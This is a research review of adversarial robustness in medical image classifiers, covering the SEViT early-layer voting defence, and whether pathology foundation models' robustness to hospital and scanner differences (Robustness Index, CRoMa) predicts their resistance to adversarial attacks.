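In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) built a defence on the apparent robustness of early layers. They had found that attacks moved a ViT's tokens much further in its last blocks than in its first ones. (A block is one of a ViT's 12 repeated stages, which other papers call layers.) They therefore trained a small extra classifier after each block to make the diagnosis from that block's patch tokens. They used patch tokens because the class tokens of early blocks carried too little diagnostic information. SEViT's diagnosis is the majority vote of the classifiers on the first five blocks and the ViT's own final classifier.

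They tested SEViT on two yes-or-no tasks. It had to detect tuberculosis in 7,000 chest X-rays, with 10% kept for testing, and diabetic eye disease in the 3,662 retinal photographs of APTOS2019, with 20% kept for testing. On clean images, the vote lowered accuracy from 96.38% to 94.64% for the X-rays and from 97.64% to 85.62% for the retinal photographs. The second drop means about 88 more wrong diagnoses among some 730 test images. Early blocks evidently contain much of what a network needs to recognise tuberculosis in these X-rays, but less of what it needs to recognise eye disease.

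The attacks included FGSM, PGD, BIM, AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner. BIM resembles PGD but always starts from the original image. AutoPGD adjusts its step size during the attack, and Carlini–Wagner searches for a change of small Euclidean length rather than limiting the change to each pixel. Except for Carlini–Wagner, the table shows accuracy at ε = 0.03, which is 7.7 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The X-ray figures for SEViT are averages over random choices of four of the five early classifiers. The X-ray figures for the ViT alone under FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD come from *SEDA* (Imam, Almakky and colleagues, 2023), which used the same ViT and X-ray collection.

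| Attack | X-rays, ViT alone | X-rays, SEViT | Retina, ViT alone | Retina, SEViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| FGSM | 55.7% | 89.3% | 16.5% | 81.0% |
| PGD | 32.6% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| AutoPGD | 23.8% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.8% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 78.3% |

Under BIM, SEViT kept 86.8% accuracy on the X-rays and 77.1% on the retinal images. Retinal accuracy stayed between 77% and 80% under both BIM and AutoPGD for budgets from ε = 0.003 to 0.03.

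Much of this gain comes from how voting works. If an attack changes only the final classifier's vote, the correct diagnosis still wins whenever at least four of the five early classifiers are right. With only one early classifier, the same attack can force a tie, and accuracy on retinal images under PGD at ε = 0.03 was 42.1%. With two, which can together outvote the final classifier, it rose to 78.6%.

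Almalik and colleagues also used disagreement between the classifiers to detect attacks. For each pair, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists of probabilities,

D(p, q) = sum over classes k of p_k · log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero when the lists are the same and grows as they differ. They squared the values for all pairs, in both orders, added them up and took the square root. If this score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image. When all six classifiers give tuberculosis a probability of 90%, the score is 0. If an attack lowers the final classifier's figure to 10% and leaves the other five alone, each of the ten comparisons that involve it gives 1.76, and the score rises to 5.6.

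For attacked images that fooled the ViT, the average detection AUROC was 0.93 for PGD, BIM, AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner, but 0.76 for FGSM on retinal images. Detection was worse when the researchers included failed attacks, many of which had small budgets and hardly changed the predictions.

All these results assume an attacker who knows everything about the ViT but does not know that the early classifiers exist. The attacker therefore does not try to change the early classifiers' votes or keep the classifiers in agreement. Almalik and colleagues call this a grey-box setting and leave a full white-box test to future work. They also cite earlier research in which attacks on ViTs were stronger when they targeted intermediate representations as well as the final class token.

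No published study appears to have run that test on SEViT. *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023), which proposes another defence for medical ViTs, describes SEViT as effective in a grey-box setting. Imam and colleagues replaced the early classifiers with small CNNs, added adversarial training and then trained a single compact network to imitate the combined system. Accuracy on X-rays under AutoPGD at ε = 0.03 rose to 92.5%, from 81.3% for SEViT with three early classifiers. They report no attack aimed at the early classifiers either.

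### Attacking the early layers directly

An experiment on ordinary photographs comes much closer to answering this question. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a 152-layer ResNet, using CIFAR-10 images. They first attacked the final classifier at 8 grey levels. As in Su and colleagues' work, accuracy fell only slightly in most layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few.

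They then attacked classifiers directly at five depths, from the very start of the network to near its end, and each attack reduced its target's accuracy to 0%. Each attack mostly affected layers near its target. Attacks on early layers did little to middle or late ones, and attacks on middle layers did little to early or late ones. The early layers of this network were therefore not robust at 8 grey levels, and had survived the first attack because it targeted a different part of the network.

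A voting system might still resist attack, because an attacker has to mislead several classifiers with one small change, and the changes that mislead an early layer and a late one may conflict. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested a similar defence on the ResNet and a ViT of the same size as SEViT's. When they averaged the scores from all layers and attacked the average, the system lost its accuracy at around 3 grey levels, about the same as the last layer alone. SEViT counts votes instead of averaging scores, but the result gives little reason to expect early layers to add much protection against an informed attacker.

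Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported better results with a more elaborate system, which limits the influence of any single layer when combining them and gives the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found that most of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels, it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but under attacks adapted to the defence it kept 11% and 14%. These figures are based on 100 test images per dataset and correct an earlier version of the report, in which a programming error had allowed changes to the images ten times too large.

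### Measuring each layer's own resistance

A layer's accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack with the same budget, because another attack may do more damage. The 40% accuracy that Su and colleagues measured in early layers is such a limit, as are the SEViT results. These results show that an attack can change a network's output without erasing the class from its early layers, but not how hard it would be to erase.

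The direct attacks by Fort and Lakshminarayanan rule out strong resistance in the layers they tested, but they can't rank those layers. Every targeted classifier, early or late, fell to 0% accuracy when the attack could change pixels by up to 8 grey levels. Early layers could still withstand somewhat larger changes than late layers below that limit. On medical images, where an undefended network may fail below one grey level, such a difference could matter.

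To find out, researchers could fit a fixed readout to every block of a diagnostic ViT using clean images, then attack each readout separately with a minimum-distance attack to estimate each image's input margin. They would have to compare the readouts only on images that all of them classify correctly, since early readouts make more mistakes even without an attack. If early layers resist attack, their readouts should have larger input margins than the final classifier. Equal or smaller margins would mean that the early layers survived earlier tests only because the attacks did not target them.

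Input margins for single readouts would not give the robust accuracy of a system like SEViT, so the researchers would also need to attack the combined vote. On the X-rays, the ViT alone kept about 92% accuracy at ε = 0.003 and between 24% and 56% at ε = 0.03, depending on the attack. Attacks with budgets in that range would show whether the early votes add any protection once the attacker knows about them.

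## Does separation across hospitals and scanners predict resistance to attack?

Pathology researchers already test whether hidden layers are robust to differences between hospitals and scanners. They check whether a foundation model places tiles of the same tissue close together when the tiles come from different sources. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, notes that Histoboard, a public site for comparing pathology models, now includes such a benchmark. If these scores also predicted resistance to attack, a hospital could use them to choose a resistant model without running any attacks.

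A new scanner and an attack both change the pixels but not the tissue, so a model that is robust to one might also be robust to the other. No study was designed to test this, but the published results allow a first check.

### Why the hospital shows up in the representation

Hospitals cut, fix and stain tissue differently and use different scanners. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual training methods for pathology foundation models capture any difference between images, including technical ones. Because the training uses no diagnoses, nothing in it teaches the model that the shape of a nucleus matters more than the shade of a stain.

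This does harm when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a cancer centre supplies most of the malignant slides and a general hospital most of the benign ones. A classifier can then score well by recognising the cancer centre's stain, but it will misdiagnose benign tissue from that centre. Hospital and diagnosis are linked in this way in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each of its site codes stands for one combination of institution and cancer type, so recognising the site reveals the cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026).

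In some models, representations depend more on the hospital than on the tissue. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) clustered the representations that one model, Phikon-v2, produced for lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. They compared the clusters with the hospital and cancer labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The index was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for the presence of cancer. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model fell into a single group.

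### The Robustness Index and PathoROB

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index to measure whether tissue class or hospital dominates. The first version was a ratio, with values above 1 when tissue class outweighed hospital among a tile's 50 nearest neighbours. Only Virchow2 scored above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy using nine of the ten models tested.

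Kömen and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 0 to 1 and made it the central measure of PathoROB, a public benchmark with tiles from 34 medical centres. For each tile, one finds the k nearest neighbours in the hidden layer, leaving out tiles from the same slide, and counts two kinds:

- SO neighbours have the same tissue class but come from another hospital.
- OS neighbours have another tissue class but come from the same hospital.

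The index pools these counts over all tiles:

RI = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS).

The index excludes neighbours that share both tissue class and hospital, or neither, because they can't show which of the two matters more. An index of 1 means that every remaining neighbour shares only the tissue class, and 0 means that every one shares only the hospital.

None of the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data.

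### CRoMa: a margin for every tile

The index counts neighbours but ignores how far away they are, and it leaves out any tile that has no SO or OS neighbour among its nearest k. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens propose the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) to fix both problems. For each tile, they search outwards until they have found the m nearest neighbours of each kind, however far away those are. Writing d_SO and d_OS for the average distances to the two groups, the margin is

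CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the tissue dominates. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the margin.

The table shows one malignant tile from hospital A in two imaginary models.

| Neighbour | Kind | Distance in model X | Distance in model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, hospital A | Not counted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
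| Malignant, hospital B | SO | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Benign, hospital A | OS | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Benign, hospital B | Not counted | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With k = 4, the tile adds one SO and one OS neighbour to the Robustness Index in both models, so the index for this tile alone would be 0.5. With m = 1, its CRoMa is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 in model X but 0.01/0.21 = 0.05 in model Y, where a benign tile from the same hospital is almost as close as the malignant one from another hospital. With k = 1, the tile wouldn't count towards the index, but its CRoMa would stay the same.

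Like the silhouette score, CRoMa compares a tile's distances to its own class with its distances to another class. But CRoMa makes the comparison deliberately hard by taking same-class tiles from a different hospital and other-class tiles from the tile's own hospital. A model can therefore have an excellent silhouette score within each hospital and a negative CRoMa.

### What CRoMa found in 20 models

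Grisi and colleagues used m = 5 and computed the margins of 20 foundation models on the Camelyon part of PathoROB, which consists of 20,400 lymph-node tiles from two hospitals. At k = 11, the usual setting for this dataset, only 10% to 46% of the tiles would have counted towards the Robustness Index, depending on the model. A tile's nearest informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest tile.

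The median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 were positive. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at identifying the hospital, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Model | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below 0 | Average of lowest tenth | Accuracy at naming the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 | 95.7% |
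| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 | 95.4% |
| Virchow | 0.16 | 22.1% | −0.18 | 94.4% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 | 97.8% |
| UNI2-h | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 | 98.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.01 | 47.0% | −0.19 | 99.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 | 99.9% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 | 100.0% |

A margin of 0.20 means the nearest tiles of the wrong tissue from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as the nearest of the right tissue from the other hospital. In Hibou-L, the right tissue is instead about 2.6 times as far away as the wrong tissue.

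In all 20 models, the lowest-scoring tenth of tiles had a negative average, so even the best models had some tiles where the hospital dominated. A high median can hide many such tiles. Virchow2 and CONCH share the highest median, but CONCH has nearly twice as many tiles at or below zero.

For ranking models, CRoMa adds little to a much simpler measure, how easily the hospital can be identified from a model's representations. Models that made the hospital easier to identify tended to have a lower median CRoMa (rank correlation −0.94) and a lower Robustness Index (−0.95). Accuracy at telling tumour from normal tissue was between 93% and 99% in every model and correlated less strongly with CRoMa (0.56). The ranking therefore mostly reflects how strongly each model encodes the hospital, not how well it recognises cancer.

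The ranking of the models was fairly similar on other tissue. The medians ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 on four cancer types from four hospitals, and from 0.11 to 0.58 on six kinds of oesophageal tissue. The rank correlations between the three datasets were 0.88 to 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which ranked seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two datasets.

### From the representation to the diagnosis

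A classifier on top of a model doesn't have to use everything in the representation, so a strong trace of the hospital might do no harm. To test this, Grisi and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to training sets in which hospital and diagnosis were more and more closely linked. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis as fully as possible. The main test images had no such link. If a(V) is the accuracy after training at a given V, the relative change is

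g(V) = [a(V) − a(0)] / [a(0) − accuracy by chance].

If accuracy in a two-class task falls from 90% to 70%, g is −0.5, because the classifier's margin over guessing has halved from 40 points to 20. Averaging g over all values of V gives one score per model.

Models with higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 on the three datasets when the test tiles came from the same hospitals as the training tiles. They fell to 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77 for new hospitals, where the images are also unfamiliar to the classifier. This is good evidence that CRoMa predicts how much a model relies on the hospital as a shortcut, but none of these tests involved attacks.

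The problem also affects diagnoses of whole slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with six foundation models, four sets of slides and two ways of combining tiles into one diagnosis. Accuracy generally fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger. With the simpler way of combining tiles, accuracy on two types of breast cancer, averaged over all strengths of the link, was 88.8% for CONCH and 85.7% for KEEP, which both learned from images paired with text. It was 61.7% to 67.2% for the four image-only models.

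But KEEP also had the lowest average of the six on lymph-node slides, 54.8%, although its slide representations were among the least affected by which hospital the slides came from. A representation can evidently be little affected by the hospital and still support poor diagnoses.

Carretero and colleagues tried to repair the representations with ComBat, a standard correction that estimates and removes each hospital's shift and scaling of every feature. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and method. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours. Several performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

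### Fine-tuning against stains and scanners

Developers can also adjust the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method called SPECTRA. It uses a public collection of almost identical slices of tissue, which 13 staining protocols and seven scanners turned into 91 matching slides. For a tile i under one combination of stain and scanner, training rewards the model for recognising the same spot under another. In simplified form, the loss is

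−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between tile i in the first version and tile j in the second, and τ is 0.07. The sum covers the matching tile and 899 others. If the match has a similarity of 0.9 and all the others 0.7, the loss is still about 4, so the model has to pull the match closer or push the others away. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these doesn't help to find the match.

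SPECTRA raised the Robustness Index of all seven models, by 0.05 for Virchow2 and as much as 0.37 for Phikon-v2. Nearest-neighbour accuracy at recognising tissue hardly changed. The index gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. But the models also became better at matching tiles across scanners and stains not used in training. On average, they found the right tile among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% of the time across stains.

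Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with a method they don't describe and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. After this, the clusters in Phikon-v2 matched the presence of cancer (0.67) instead of the hospital (0.01). H-Optimus-0 could originally match tiles across scanners only in its last few blocks, but after fine-tuning it could do so about eight blocks earlier. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also found fewer traces of the source dataset after training a small add-on with strongly altered images.

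### Why a scanner test can miss an attack

A scanner's consistent effect on the pixels may carry over to the hidden layer. Filiot and colleagues found that, in H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed mainly to shift the hidden-layer representations of all the tiles by a similar amount in the same direction. Tests with a handful of scanners and stains therefore cover only a few of the ways pixels can change. An attacker can separately change each of the 150,528 colour values in a tile of 224 by 224 pixels.

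A single unit could add up half of an image's 150,528 input values and subtract the other half. If a new scanner brightens every pixel by 20 grey levels, the changes cancel and the unit's output stays the same. But an attacker who raises the first half by one level and lowers the second half by one level changes the output by 150,528. The unit would pass any test of changes in overall brightness and still be extremely sensitive to an attack.

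Strong hospital or scanner effects may be a warning sign that a model is vulnerable to attack. If brightening an image by 20 levels moves a linear unit a long way, brightening it by one level moves the unit a twentieth as far, and an attacker can make that change too. Weak effects don't imply that a model is resistant, however.

### One noise pattern, many models

Wang and colleagues attacked models in these rankings with a fixed noise pattern. They derived it from UNI2-h and tested it on 7,180 tiles of nine kinds of colorectal tissue from 50 patients. Under attack, UNI2-h's accuracy was 12.27%, about what guessing would achieve among nine equally common classes. Among the models not used to make the pattern, Virchow2's accuracy fell to 25.52%, while Prov-GigaPath's fell only from 96.42% to 48.69%.

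Before the attack, the tissue types formed distinct groups in two-dimensional UMAP and PCA plots. Afterwards, the PCA plot showed a single tight cluster, and the UMAP plot showed the types mixed together. The linear classifier's probabilities spread over the wrong tissue types without concentrating on one. Smooth muscle was less affected, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its even texture.

Here the class groups seem to have merged rather than swapped places, which would have left separation scores intact. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack destroyed the linear separability of the classes. But they measured accuracy with a fixed readout, which could also fail if the attack shifted all tiles in the same direction and left the classes separable. The tight PCA cluster suggests that the attack did more than shift the tiles, but confirming this would require refitting the readout.

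Combining tiles into a diagnosis for the whole slide didn't remove the effect. A pattern derived from CONCH reduced a slide-level system's accuracy at predicting a tumour's oestrogen-receptor status from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all the system's diagnostic tasks, the drop was smaller, from 54.2% to 49.1%.

### The two rankings side by side

An attack that uses a fixed pattern resembles a new scanner in that it changes every tile in the same way. If robustness to differences between hospitals protects against any attack, it should protect against this one. None of the studies compares the two rankings, so the table combines figures from separate papers.

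| Model | Median CRoMa on Camelyon | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy with the noise pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.20 | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Virchow | 0.16 | Not stated | 24.5% |
| UNI2-h (source of the pattern) | 0.04 | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.01 | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Virchow2 had one of the best margins but lost 72 percentage points. Prov-GigaPath, in which the hospital dominated almost half of the tiles, lost 48. CONCH has the same median margin as Virchow2 but lost only 17. In these results, a high CRoMa does not guarantee that a model will resist the pattern.

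But the comparison has serious limits. It covers only five models, and UNI2-h doesn't belong in the ranking because the pattern was made for it. The CRoMa values come from lymph nodes, while the accuracies come from colorectal tissue whose stain colours the dataset's makers had already normalised. The representations may also differ, since Wang and colleagues used only the class token, while CRoMa's 2,560 features for Virchow2 probably include an average of the patch tokens.

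The greatest difficulty is that the effect of a transferred attack depends on the target model's similarity to the source model as well as its fragility. Virchow2 may have lost more than Prov-GigaPath because its features are more like those of UNI2-h. Unlike the others, CONCH learned from images paired with text. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 23 models, found that two image-only models tend to agree more about a tile's neighbours than an image-only model and one trained with text do. This could explain why the pattern affected CONCH so little.

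Adding a defence also changed the order of the models. Wang and colleagues added "robustness tokens", extra inputs trained to stabilise the features. With these tokens, accuracy under the same pattern was 14.4% for UNI2-h and 19.9% for Virchow, while Prov-GigaPath's dropped from 48.7% to 10.0%. Prov-GigaPath lost its apparent advantage even though the tokens barely affected its accuracy on clean tiles.

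### Attacking each model directly

Building attacks separately for each model avoids the similarity problem. Marza and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to each model's features on 12 datasets, attacked the images with PGD and measured the drop in F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The attack budget was 0.0015, the largest in the main kidney comparison. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fiftieth of the budget for the fixed pattern.

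Virchow2 now did best, losing 33.6 points, just ahead of UNI2-h, which lost 34.3. Filiot and colleagues later repeated this test and included Prov-GigaPath, which lost 40.6 points, while Virchow2 lost 31.1. The two models had ranked in the opposite order under the transferred pattern.

The wider ranking does not favour hospital robustness as a predictor, although the evidence above seems to. For the eleven image-only models that appear in both *THUNDER* and the CRoMa study, the rank correlation between a higher median CRoMa and a smaller drop under attack is only 0.24, calculated from the two published tables. With 11 models, it would have to exceed about 0.6 to be clearly different from chance. For example, H-optimus-1 has a higher CRoMa than Phikon (0.08 versus −0.20) but lost more points (58.0 versus 34.4).

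Models trained with text weaken the relation further. MUSK and UNI2-h have the same median CRoMa, 0.04, but MUSK lost 69.3 points, twice as many as UNI2-h. CONCH's rank total implies that it ranks 15th of the 23 models for resistance to direct attack. Adding MUSK and CONCH lowers the correlation to about 0.03. CONCH's rank also suggests that the fixed pattern may have done little harm to it because it differs from UNI2-h, not because it is hard to attack.

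### Does fine-tuning help against attacks?

Filiot and colleagues measured both separation across hospitals and scanners and resistance to attack on the same models, before and after fine-tuning, so their results are the closest thing yet to a joint benchmark. The loss is the drop in F1 under PGD attack, in points.

| Model | Robustness Index before | Robustness Index after | Loss before | Loss after |
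|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 32.7 | 26.2 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 31.1 | 7.7 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 | 0.868 | 33.7 | 27.6 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 | 0.875 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 35.7 | 23.2 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 31.0 | 24.1 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 32.2 | 24.5 |
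| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 41.9 | 38.8 |

All ten models became more robust to differences between hospitals and lost less under attack. The average loss fell from 35 points to 26. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of robustness have something in common, because each model is compared with itself.

Across the ten models, the rise in the robustness index was only weakly related to the gain in resistance to attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.15. A stronger relationship would be expected if better robustness to hospitals had reduced the damage from attacks. Phikon-v2's index rose the most, by 0.34, but its loss under attack fell by only 3 points. Virchow2's index rose by 0.06, and its loss fell by 23 points. The correlation between a higher index and a smaller loss is 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.51 after, but neither is reliable with ten models.

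Fine-tuning may instead have reduced sensitivity to small input changes in general. SPECTRA trains models to bring different versions of a tile closer together in the hidden layer, which penalises shifts in a tile's hidden representation when its pixels change. Some of this stability could extend to noise, by an amount that depends on the model. Separating the effect of matching across scanners from that of extra training would require a control that fine-tunes the same models on the same tiles without the matching.

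Virchow2's loss of only 7.7 points also needs checking with a stronger attack. Filiot and colleagues used only PGD and ran it in mixed precision, which stores some numbers with fewer digits to save time. Very small gradients can then round to zero, which would make PGD look weaker than it is. There is no evidence that this happened, but gradient masking has produced large false gains in robustness in other defended networks.

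### A joint benchmark

Settling the question would require measuring both separation and resistance to attack on the same tiles with the same readout. Researchers could start with the 20 models in the CRoMa study and tiles from several hospitals, using the same features for every measurement. For each model, they would compute CRoMa, ordinary class separation and how accurately the hospital can be predicted. They would then fit a linear classifier on clean tiles from patients outside the test set, estimate each test tile's input margin and check the results with AutoAttack.

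Transferred attacks need a separate score. Each model would in turn be the source of attacks on the others, and the analysis would control for how closely the source and target models agree on which images are neighbours. Otherwise a model could rank highly just because it differs from the others.

With 20 models, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Even a strong correlation could come from a common cause such as the amount of training data, which already correlates with the Robustness Index. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning would help rule this out, provided that each comparison included a control fine-tuned without matching across scanners.

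CRoMa also gives every tile its own margin, so the benchmark could compare tiles within a single model. If hospital robustness protects against attack, tiles with a negative CRoMa should need smaller changes to flip the diagnosis than tiles with a positive one. The comparison should match tiles by feature margin, the quantity that margin consistency relies on, because a tile near a decision boundary could have both a low CRoMa and a small input margin, whichever hospital it came from.
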